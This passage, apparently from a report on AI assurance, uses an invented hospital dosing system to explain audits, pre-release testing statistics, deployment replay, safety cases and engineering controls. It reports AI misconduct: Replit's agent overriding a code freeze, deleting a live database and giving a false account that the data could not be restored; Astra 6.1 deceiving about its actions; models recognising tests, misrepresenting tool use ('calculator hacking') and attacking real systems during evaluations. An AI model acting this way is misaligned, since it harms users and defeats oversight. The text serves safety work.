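METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. It also acknowledged that some of its editing decisions were influenced by concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators, but it stood by its findings. LessWrong readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised the investigation's narrow scope and OpenAI's power over the text. One called for "NTSB-level access" and editorial independence. Others pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back to see more data, and that their report was much better than having only the company's account.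 Both points are fair, but a company still has leverage over investigators if it can decline future investigations.

Financial auditors face a similar pressure, because the companies they examine pay them. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) records a workshop at which the legal scholar Daniel Ho called for outside auditors who are themselves open to audit. He argued that institutional design, including who selects and funds auditors and what they must disclose, can matter more than additional tests. Another speaker, Jacob Metcalf, described a New York City law that requires employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools. He said that many companies had not put an audit on their websites, and that the published audits would be hard for job seekers to understand.

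The hospital's audit results also need to reach people who can act on them. If an audit traces a month of overdoses to a faulty kidney rule, the affected patients and their doctors need to know which doses were wrong. The supplier has to tell every other hospital running the same version, because the rule may be changing their patients' doses too.

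## Testing at scale before release

Testing before release can find faults that an audit might catch only after patients have been harmed, such as a faulty kidney rule that causes a month of overdoses. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system matches its specification, from validation, which checks that it meets its users' needs where they will use it. Assurance, which is justified confidence that the system is safe enough, draws on both kinds of check and on knowledge of the design.

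Suppose the hospital's specification requires the software to block any warfarin dose above 10 mg. A tester can verify this by ordering 11 mg. Validation might reveal that doctors on a busy ward get around the block by writing the order on paper, where no software checks it. The software would have passed verification, but patients would still get the wrong dose.

### Testing people and software together

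A test of the AI system alone measures how many harmful orders it produces. The risk to patients comes from the harmful orders still in force when the dose is due, and their number also depends on the pharmacists. If the system produces ten harmful orders a day and pharmacists catch 80% of them, two get through. Suppose a new version produces only five a day, but explains them so plausibly that pharmacists catch only half. An average of 2.5 a day would then get through, so the better model would make the hospital slightly less safe.

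Nuclear regulators ask for a test of the crew and control room together. NUREG-0711, the guide that the NRC uses to review the human-factors work on a control room, calls this integrated system validation. The plant's designers first verify that the control room has the alarms, displays and controls that the operators' tasks require. Crews then work through realistic scenarios, including equipment failures and heavy workloads, in a full simulator. The guide warns against using crews who helped with the design or whom managers picked for being unusually good. It also separates measures that decide whether the design passes, such as whether the crew kept the reactor within its limits, from diagnostic measures such as workload, which help explain a failure.

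The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, takes a similar approach in its 2016 guidance on human factors. Manufacturers identify critical tasks, in which a mistake could cause serious harm, and watch representative users perform them with the final design. The guidance suggests at least 15 people from each group of users. Fifteen people have a 79% chance of revealing a problem that affects one user in ten, but only a 14% chance of revealing one that affects one in a hundred. A test this small is better at finding design faults than at measuring how often people make mistakes, so the FDA wants manufacturers to investigate the cause of each mistake.

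The hospital could combine these methods:

1. Technicians build a copy of the order software with invented patients and no connection to the real pharmacy.
2. Twenty pharmacists take part, including some who work nights. None helped to design the system, and they get only the training that ordinary staff would get.
3. Each works a full simulated shift of 500 orders, with phone calls and false alarms. Five of the orders are harmful, copied from mistakes that the AI system really made.
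4. In some shifts the hold button fails, the network goes down, or alarms arrive in a flood.
5. The testers count the harmful orders still in force when the dose is due, and the urgent sound orders that arrive late. They set a limit for each before the test begins.

If the pharmacists stop 80 of the 100 harmful orders, the 95% interval for their hit rate is about 71% to 87%. The true uncertainty is larger, because a tired pharmacist may miss several of the five harmful orders she sees. The hit rate on the ward would probably be lower, because the simulated shift contains ten times the usual proportion of harmful orders and people tend to miss rare errors more often. A second set of shifts without the AI system would show whether the system helps.

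### The rule of three

Twenty simulated shifts can't show that harmful errors are very rare. A simple calculation gives the number of cases needed. Suppose testers check *n* independent orders from the AI system and find no harmful errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

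$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, and −ln 0.05 is 2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The hospital needs about 3,000 clean cases to show that the harmful-error rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 300,000 to show that it is below 1 in 100,000, which would mean one harmful order every ten days.

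The hospital processes 300,000 orders in a month, but someone has to check each of the AI system's answers. At five minutes per order, checking 3,000 takes 250 hours, and checking 300,000 takes 25,000 hours, or more than 12 working years. If the checkers miss 20% of harmful errors, the bound rises to 3/(0.8*n*), and the smaller test needs 3,750 clean cases instead of 3,000.

A good system can also fail by bad luck. One with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of making at least one harmful error in 3,000 orders. A longer test can allow for a few errors:

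| Harmful errors found | 95% upper bound | Orders needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 10,500 |

The testers have to choose the test's length in advance. If they keep extending a failed test until the results look acceptable, the 95% figure is no longer valid.

### The driving calculation

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND made this arithmetic well known in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, an automated car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death before developers could show that it was at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about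 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety by test driving alone before selling them.

Waymo has since collected evidence on this scale by carrying passengers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for the company, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers in the same places. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, but such crashes are rare, so the 95% interval was wide, from 39% to 99%. By September 2025, the company had reported 127 million driverless miles, less than half the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated was needed to assess deaths. The strongest figures on automated driving therefore come from use after release, so regulators and passengers had to accept the cars on other evidence.

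### What a large number can hide

The rule of three assumes the test cases resemble future ones. If newborns account for 0.2% of the hospital's orders, a random sample of 3,000 contains about six orders for newborns. Finding no harmful errors in those six is compatible with a harmful-error rate as high as 39% in that group, even though the overall result looks excellent.

The rule also assumes that failures are independent. Suppose the 3,000 orders come from 300 patients with ten orders each. If the AI system misreads a patient's weight, all ten of that patient's orders may be wrong, so the test is closer to 300 independent trials than to 3,000. If the test found no failures, it would then support an upper bound on the failure rate nearer 1 in 100 than 1 in 1,000.

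A result also applies only to the version the hospital tested. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many AI applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. The hospital could insist on a fixed version in its contract, but it would still have to retest after changing its own prompts or dosing rules.

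Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every type of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The model also reasoned about how people were overseeing it in 62% of runs testing for scheming and 76% of those testing for cheating, but in only 0.12% of real conversations.

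A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour because of it. But graders judged that reasoning about being tested affected the model's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in a more realistic simulation. A hospital's test patients should at least have ordinary names, untidy records and weights that aren't all round numbers.

### Replaying real traffic

For the realistic simulation, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took random ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a newer model write the next reply. An automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. A separate model, with fixed instructions, counted the known kinds, and the researchers used those counts to forecast how often they would occur after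 release. Once a model was released, they could run the same counts on real conversations to check the forecasts.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurred 10 times in 100,000 messages, a typical forecast might be 15 or about 7. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results, although they used a version of their software that they had updated after the model's release. They compared replay with a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, and with the simple assumption that each rate would stay the same:

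| Comparison | Result for replay |
|---|---|
| Direction of large changes across several releases | Right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts |
| GPT-5.4 rates, compared with estimates from the difficult prompts | Closer in 6 of 9 categories |
| GPT-5.4 rates, compared with assuming no change | Closer in 11 of 20 categories |
| The same comparison, for rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | Closer in 8 of 11 categories |

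Overall, replay's forecasts were no more accurate than assuming no change. Replay did better in 8 of 11 categories, but this is less impressive than it looks, because assuming no change is bound to do badly where rates changed, and nobody knows before release which rates will change. Its forecasts of direction are more useful. If replay suggested that a new version would make more kidney-related errors, the hospital would know to check for them before installing it.

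The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages for GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute the error to differences between their test software and the live service. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the two had matched, and say they have since fixed the suspected cause. In a retrospective test, the automated audit found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it, so a method can discover a new fault and still badly misjudge how common it will be in a later version.

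Replay can't reliably detect very rare faults. OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Replay also covers only the situations that people brought to the old model. If doctors began trusting a new version with chemotherapy, which they hadn't trusted to the old one, replaying last month's orders would do little to predict the result.

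The hospital would replay its own orders by giving the new version exactly the information that was available when each order was written. Including a laboratory result that arrived an hour later would make the new version look better than it could perform on the ward. Pharmacists could then check the orders on which the old and new versions disagree, plus a random sample of the rest.

Outside evaluators have more difficulty because, as OpenAI acknowledges, companies generally can't share private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The method picked the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This makes it useful for a rough comparison but not for deciding whether a rate is below a safety limit.

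### Simulated tools and users

Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on the world. Letting an untested agent change real orders would risk the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model write the tools' replies. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only access to some network services. A judge then compared a real session with a simulated one and chose which was real. It wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

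However, the judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may share blind spots. A hospital also needs the simulated replies to be accurate, not just plausible. If the simulator invents a normal clotting result for a patient whose real result was dangerous, the replay will look realistic but won't test how the system handles the dangerous result.

A model can also play the people who use the system. It might act as a nurse who leaves out the patient's weight, or who insists on a dose that the AI system has refused. This lets testers try thousands of exchanges that don't appear in past records, although a simulated nurse may be more patient and articulate than a real one late in a night shift. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns of conversation instead of one did not meaningfully improve their forecasts.

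### Searching for the worst cases

Testers can also deliberately look for bad behaviour, either with automated audits such as Petri's or through red teaming, in which experts attack the system by hand. In the hospital, a pharmacist might test the AI system by entering a child's weight in pounds instead of kilograms, and a security specialist might hide an instruction to the system in a scanned referral letter.

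These searches can find dangers that random sampling would miss, but fifty failures in a day of deliberate attack can't be turned into an error rate for ordinary use. As a compromise, Williams and colleagues suggest that testers sample risky situations more heavily and then correct for this when calculating the overall rate. If the hospital tests 1,000 orders for newborns and finds five harmful errors, the rate among newborns is 1 in 200. Because newborns account for 0.2% of orders, those errors add only 1 in 100,000 to the overall rate. The hospital should look at both figures, since the overall rate can hide an unacceptable risk to a small group.

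Pre-release tests can stop a release, as they did when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. Since the public never used the model, nobody can compare those test results with ordinary use. Published comparisons of forecasts and outcomes cover only models that developers thought good enough to release, so they may not show how well the tests detect a very bad one.

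### Silent running and staged release

Before the AI system changes any orders, the hospital can have it receive live orders and record what it would do, while doctors and pharmacists work as usual. This tests the real data feeds, including late laboratory results and duplicate records, without affecting patients. If the system disagrees with the staff on 2% of orders, pharmacists have 200 disagreements a day to review, which is about 17 hours of work at five minutes each. They should also check some of the orders on which everyone agrees, because the system may have learned the staff's mistakes.

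Silent running can't show how people will respond to the system, or what happens when one of its changes leads to another. To learn that, the hospital has to let the system act, starting with one ward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar approach to the company's releases, which move from research to use by employees to use by the public, with a safety review before each move. OpenAI also turned failures from limited internal use of its model for long tasks into new tests before it restored access.

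A ward with 200 orders a day takes 15 days to reach 3,000. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, only about three of those orders would be harmful, so a pharmacist should read every order during the trial, which takes 100 minutes a day at 30 seconds each. The hospital also needs a rule for stopping the trial, such as finding three harmful errors in the first 1,000 orders. This rule has an 8% chance of stopping the trial unnecessarily if the true rate is 1 in 1,000, and an 88% chance of stopping it if the true rate is five times higher. The hospital should also wait before adding more wards, since some harms take weeks to appear.

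### Containing the tests

Tests can cause harm. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Earlier that month, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. A realistic test of a dangerous ability gives a model the means to use that ability, and a model that believes it is in an exercise may treat a real target as part of it. A mistake in the setup can then have the same effect as a failure after release.

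Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI responded to its own incident. The company paused research work in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, then let individual jobs resume after checking each one. It isolated untrusted code more strongly, tightened network restrictions and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Its monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert indicates a likely serious violation, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A fast agent can do a lot in that hour, so the monitoring can't replace isolation.

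By November, OpenAI had decided to train its frontier models without live internet access. It also tests containment by having teams of its strongest models try to escape from the test environment. In the hospital, the test copy should have its own accounts and no route to the real dispensing cabinet. Before each test, technicians should try to send a harmless order from the copy to the pharmacy and confirm that it doesn't arrive. Someone with the power to stop the test should also be on duty.

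### Why testing is not enough

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that even good tests are not enough, and that people also need to know how a system works, how it fails, and why it has the properties that safety depends on. Engineers can often answer these questions for conventional software by examining its design. They can't for a language model, whose errors come from huge numbers of individually rare defects. Further training removes some of these defects but leaves others that the tests never triggered.

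Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to treat the AI component as an untrusted black box and check its output from outside while it runs. They call this "safe use of AI" and consider the alternative, making the AI itself safe, intractable.

An external check can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the AI system makes a harmful error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 orders, and a separate check misses fewer than 1 in 100 of those errors. Fewer than 1 in 100,000 orders would then be harmful and get past the check. The hospital could support the first figure by testing the AI system on 3,000 orders and finding no harmful errors, and the second by running the check on 300 harmful orders and finding that it catches them all. This takes 3,300 cases instead of 300,000, but confidence is somewhat lower because either bound could be wrong. The calculation fails if the 300 harmful orders are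 easier to catch than the AI system's real mistakes.

Some checks are simple enough for engineers to understand fully. A fixed limit of 10 mg will stop a tenfold overdose of warfarin, and a programmer can confirm this by reading a few lines of code. But the limit won't stop a change from 3 mg to 6 mg, which is right for some patients and dangerous for others. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such cases may need a second AI system to check the first, and say the checker should be different and demonstrably more reliable. Showing that it is more reliable takes more testing. Their short position paper presents no new data, and its argument is strongest against relying on tests alone.

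### Safety cases

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend combining tests and engineering arguments in an assurance case. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper on adapting the method to frontier AI, notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. Anthropic adopts the UK AI Safety Institute's definition, which refers to a given application in a given environment, so a case for adult wards would not cover newborns.

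Lee and colleagues describe the usual structure as claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Part of the hospital's case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system makes a harmful error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 adult orders | 3,000 clean orders from a replay | A new version of the model |
| A separate check catches at least 99% of those errors | 300 harmful test orders, all caught | Real errors that differ from the test orders |
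| Pharmacists can hold a flagged order before the dose is due | Simulated shifts and timed test orders | Fewer staff at night |

The argument connects these claims. The check protects a patient only if a pharmacist acts on its warning in time, so the case fails without the third row, however good the other figures are. Writing the case this way also helps the hospital recognise when to reopen it, for example when the supplier announces a new model.

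Lee and colleagues explain why such cases are harder to make for AI than for a reactor or an aircraft. Developers may learn what a model can do only after training it, and they often have no agreed right answer to test it against. They may then argue that the system is no worse than current practice, but this argument is weak if nobody has measured current practice.

A safety case can also become a way to justify a decision that somebody has already made. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire, in part because those involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe.

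To guard against this, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives.) According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone other than the author would look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report, and the training team would have to respond. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist could each veto the run. If nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

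The technical part of the proposal covers alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers would track whether models recognise tests, set thresholds that block further progress, and store agents' transcripts so that nobody could alter them. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of the finished model. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

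thezvi welcomes the list but doubts that completing every item would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI system. He wants the board and technical staff to have vetoes too, since the proposed reviewers all come from senior management. He would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. A hospital could apply this rule to overdoses that a dose limit blocks, because they show how often patients depend on that one limit.

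By November, OpenAI had begun applying the idea. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now link to an approved safety case, and that a central service can cut a job off from its model within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The link shows that someone approved the safety case, but its argument could still be unsound.

Outsiders are starting to examine parts of the evidence. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether any model attempted it during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal the attempt.

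Apollo plans to publish two reports and state their limitations. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. thezvi considers the assessors credible but says the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

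## Engineering measures compared with policy-only controls

A policy-only control is a rule, instruction or promise that nothing enforces at the moment of action. Sam Altman's pledge to evaluators was a control of this kind, so OpenAI was free to sign narrower agreements. An engineering measure is a control built into a system or its surroundings, and it works whether or not anyone remembers a rule.

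Policy-only controls exist at four levels:

| Level | Hospital example | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | The prompt tells the AI system never to raise a warfarin dose without a clotting result from the past 24 hours | The model, on every order |
| Rule for staff | Pharmacists must check the date of the clotting result before approving a higher dose | Each pharmacist, on every order |
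| Company commitment | The supplier promises to withdraw any version that makes more than one harmful error in 1,000 orders | The supplier's managers, at a cost to their own business |
| Law | A statute requires the hospital to have a competent person oversee the system | The hospital's managers, and a regulator who checks on them |

A staff rule or a law could require a clotting result from the past 24 hours before anyone raises a patient's warfarin dose, but both rely on the pharmacist on duty to comply, including overnight. The law may carry a fine, but the fine comes only after the harm. Order software could enforce the same requirement by rejecting a higher dose unless the patient's record contains that result.

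Whether a control is an engineering measure or policy-only depends on how it is enforced, not on its name. Permission settings that an agent can edit restrain it no more than an instruction would. A written procedure becomes an engineering measure once software blocks further steps until it has been followed.

Policy-only controls can still have an effect. In Gomez's experiment with faulty programming tests, a written policy cut cheating by almost 60%. If a policy reduced the hospital's harmful orders by the same proportion, about four of the ten a day would remain.

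### The hierarchy of controls

Occupational safety specialists rank controls by how well they generally work. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the public health agency of the United States, has five levels, with the preferred one at the top:

| Level | Workplace example | Possible hospital equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Don't let the AI system change chemotherapy orders |
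| Substitution | Replace solvent-based ink with plant-based ink | Have the system suggest doses instead of changing them |
| Engineering controls | Put a barrier around a machine | Build a dose limit into the order software |
| Administrative controls | Train staff, rotate jobs, schedule breaks | Tell pharmacists to check the clotting result |
| Personal protective equipment | Gloves and respirators | No close equivalent |

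The CDC's hierarchy of controls for workplace hazards ranks elimination, substitution and engineering controls above administrative controls and protective equipment because the first three need little from the people at risk, while the last two take constant effort from workers and supervisors. The CDC says the best engineering controls are part of the original design, prevent users from interfering with them, and don't make the work harder.

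The ranking is older than most of the evidence for it. *The Hierarchy of Controls as an Approach to Visualize the Impact* notes that several national safety institutes recommend the hierarchy even though it has attracted little scientific interest. The broadest test is *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022), which reviewed 100 studies of 120 interventions. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches, particularly when they worked without anyone on site having to decide to use them. For example, a saw guard works this way if the manufacturer fixes it in place instead of leaving the worker to fit it each morning.

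Training and coaching were less effective. Dyreborg and colleagues say that training is still essential but doesn't work without other efforts. Laws and their enforcement had modest effects, which can add up because laws reach so many workplaces. Suppose a law prevented 5% of harmful orders in 1,000 hospitals like the invented one, while a dose limit prevented 80% in ten of them. The law would prevent 182,500 harmful orders a year and the dose limit 29,200.

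The review supports the ranking but does not prove it for AI. Only about a third of the studies were of high quality, the search ended in July 2015, and the reviewers could not assess whether failed interventions had gone unpublished. Employers may also choose engineering controls for the hazards that are easiest to engineer away, which would explain some of the controls' advantage.

Hospitals mostly use the lower levels of the hierarchy. In *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017) classified 42 safety measures that teams in four British hospitals had planned after looking for hazards in their own work. Of these, 35 were administrative, six were engineering and one was substitution. They doubt that the 35 are weak just because they are administrative. "Training" can mean a slide show or a realistic simulation with the whole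 team, but both have the same rank in the hierarchy. The ranking also doesn't account for whether a measure fits its hazard. If nurses make an error because they don't know a procedure, teaching them may work better than new equipment.

These objections are reasons not to apply the hierarchy mechanically, but they are not evidence that the 35 administrative measures worked. The study classified plans and did not measure their results. The classification was also uncertain, since two of the researchers at first disagreed on about one measure in seven. One measure they counted as engineering was software that would not release a prescription until a pharmacist had checked it. Designers call this a forcing function, a feature that stops people from continuing until they have taken a required step. It guarantees that a pharmacist clicks a button, but how well she checks the prescription still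 depends on her attention.

### Why a constraint is usually better than a rule

A rule prevents harm only if someone remembers it, understands that it applies, and obeys it. A heavy workload makes people forget rules and miss the cases they cover. Incentives make people less willing to obey, for example when a ward is waiting for its drugs and the manager counts orders per hour. A built-in constraint does not depend on memory, understanding or obedience at the moment of action. So if a rule and a constraint address the same hazard equally accurately, the hospital should prefer the constraint.

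The constraint still depends on people to choose the limit, program it and keep it working. But they can do this during office hours, test the result and ask a colleague to check it, while the pharmacist on the night shift has none of these advantages.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) use past disasters to explain how organisations let safety rules decay. Staff may carry out risk management as an end in itself, until it has little to do with the actual risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, called a related process the "normalization of deviance". In the hospital, each check skipped without harm would make the next one easier to skip.

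A fatal crash shows what can happen when a manufacturer relies on a rule for users. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, turned on hit a truck that was crossing a highway in Florida. Tesla's guidance told drivers to stay engaged. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) cites the NTSB's finding that the design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods and use Autopilot in ways that went against Tesla's warnings. Dobbe concludes that designers should change the conditions in which people make errors, and Tesla could have done so by having the system restrict its use when the driver stopped responding.

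Constraints are preferable to rules only when both address the same hazard, because a rule can often cover more. Suppose a dose limit stops every order above 10 mg of warfarin, and so stops three of the ten harmful orders a day. A rule requiring pharmacists to compare every changed dose with the laboratory results applies to nine of the ten, including those three, but pharmacists follow it successfully only 40% of the time. The rule alone would stop 3.6 harmful orders a day and the limit alone would stop three. Together they would stop 5.4, which is the three above the limit plus 40% of the other six that the rule covers.

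### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using Replit's coding agent to build an app for his software community, SaaStr. He declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent ran unauthorised commands anyway and deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to SaaStr's published account, Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent to stop making changes, including eleven times in capital letters.

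The freeze was an instruction to the model, and nothing on Replit's platform enforced it. The agent also worked directly on live data because the app used one database for both development and real customers, which the SaaStr team had not realised. After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. The agent also said it had panicked, but its own account is weak evidence of why it ran the commands.

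Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion was unacceptable and "should never be possible". He announced automatic separation of the development and live databases, better tools for restoring data, and a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Separating the databases took longer than issuing an instruction would have. heise's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database* reported that the separation was still in beta and would reach all users over the following weeks.

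Replit's documentation now states that the agent cannot modify the live database and instead queries a read-only copy. A customer can test this by asking the agent to delete an unimportant live record and checking whether the attempt fails. Testing cannot give the same confidence in a warning written in capital letters, because an agent that obeys it a hundred times may still ignore it the next time.

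The separation leaves other ways to reach the data. When a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to the live one, including deleted columns and tables. The software flags changes that could delete data, lets the user test the app on a copy, and waits for approval. The approval step is a permission prompt, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw in such prompts. Replit's restriction covers only the live database it manages, so a customer who connects the app to a different database needs to restrict access there too.

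SaaStr believes the separation would have prevented this deletion but says the platform still can't enforce a true code freeze. Replit therefore built a constraint against the loss of live data but still relies largely on instructions to prevent unwanted code changes. The case is a single incident, described mainly by the customer and the company. Nobody has published deletion rates from before and after the change, so the case is better evidence that instructions can fail than of how often they do.

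### A drug alert that blocked the order

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals that compared an engineering measure with a staff procedure for the same hazard. Warfarin is much more likely to cause bleeding when a patient also takes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Under the usual procedure, a pharmacist phoned any clinician who ordered both. Strom and Schinnar's team built a block into the ordering software for half of nearly 2,000 clinicians, chosen at random.

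Penn Medicine calls the block a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could get past it, but only by the deliberately inconvenient method of phoning the pharmacy or stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the group without the block, they applied the same test to orders that would have triggered it.

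| | Block in the software | Phone call from a pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts, or orders that would have triggered one | 194 | 148 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 57.2% | 13.5% |
| Treatment delayed or missed because of the block | 4 patients | Not applicable |

The block worked much better than the procedure. But one patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The researchers found no infection or clot caused by the delays, but the university's ethics board ended the trial early. Before the trial, the board had been so sure the block would work that it questioned whether it was ethical to leave half the clinicians without it.

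The trial measured what clinicians ordered, not how many patients bled, so Strom and Schinnar couldn't tell whether the block prevented more harm than it caused. The comparison may also overstate the block's benefit, because an order that a clinician changed after a pharmacist phoned at 15 minutes would not have counted as a success. The figures come from fewer than 100 patients, many of whom generated several alerts.

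Four delays are a lot when the block affected only 52 patients, but the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 19%, so the true risk could be much lower or higher. If a classifier in the invented hospital wrongly held 40 sound orders a day and delays occurred at the same rate, about three patients a day would go without treatment they needed. The hospital would have to measure both this harm and the harm the classifier prevented, then compare them.

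The wording of the alert may have contributed. Clinicians who needed the antibiotic urgently saw an instruction to contact the pharmacy, but those ordering warfarin saw only an instruction to stop the antibiotic first. A better block might alert a pharmacist automatically, show the clinician that the order is waiting, and raise an alarm if the order is still unresolved when the dose is due.

A softer alert doesn't solve the problem either. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested a different alert for clinicians who ordered warfarin together with certain painkillers. Clinicians had to respond to it but could then carry on, and it did no better than an ordinary alert. The block also seemed to lose some of its effect after the first three months, possibly because clinicians learned how to get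 round it, although the two groups still differed at the end.

Penn Medicine reported that the hospitals went back to phone calls from pharmacists, and that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, some for good reasons. When some patients need a blocked combination of drugs, the override needs as much testing as the block.

### Green's case against requiring human oversight

Many laws and government policies respond to the risks of AI by requiring a person to oversee it. Green (2021) examined 41 such policies on government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight they require. Green also argued that the policies lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm.

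Green's worry would apply to the hospital if managers learned that the AI system makes ten harmful errors a day and responded by assigning pharmacists who miss most of them. The managers would still tell patients that a professional checks every change. If a patient died, the supplier could cite the pharmacist's approval in its defense, and the managers could cite the policy. Without the policy, the managers might have refused to buy the system. Research by Aoki suggests that people initially trust an AI system more when told that a human is in the loop, so the policy could also reassure patients without protecting them.

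Green wants to shift responsibility to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show empirically that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. This is also a policy, but it applies before the system is used, when people have time to examine the evidence.

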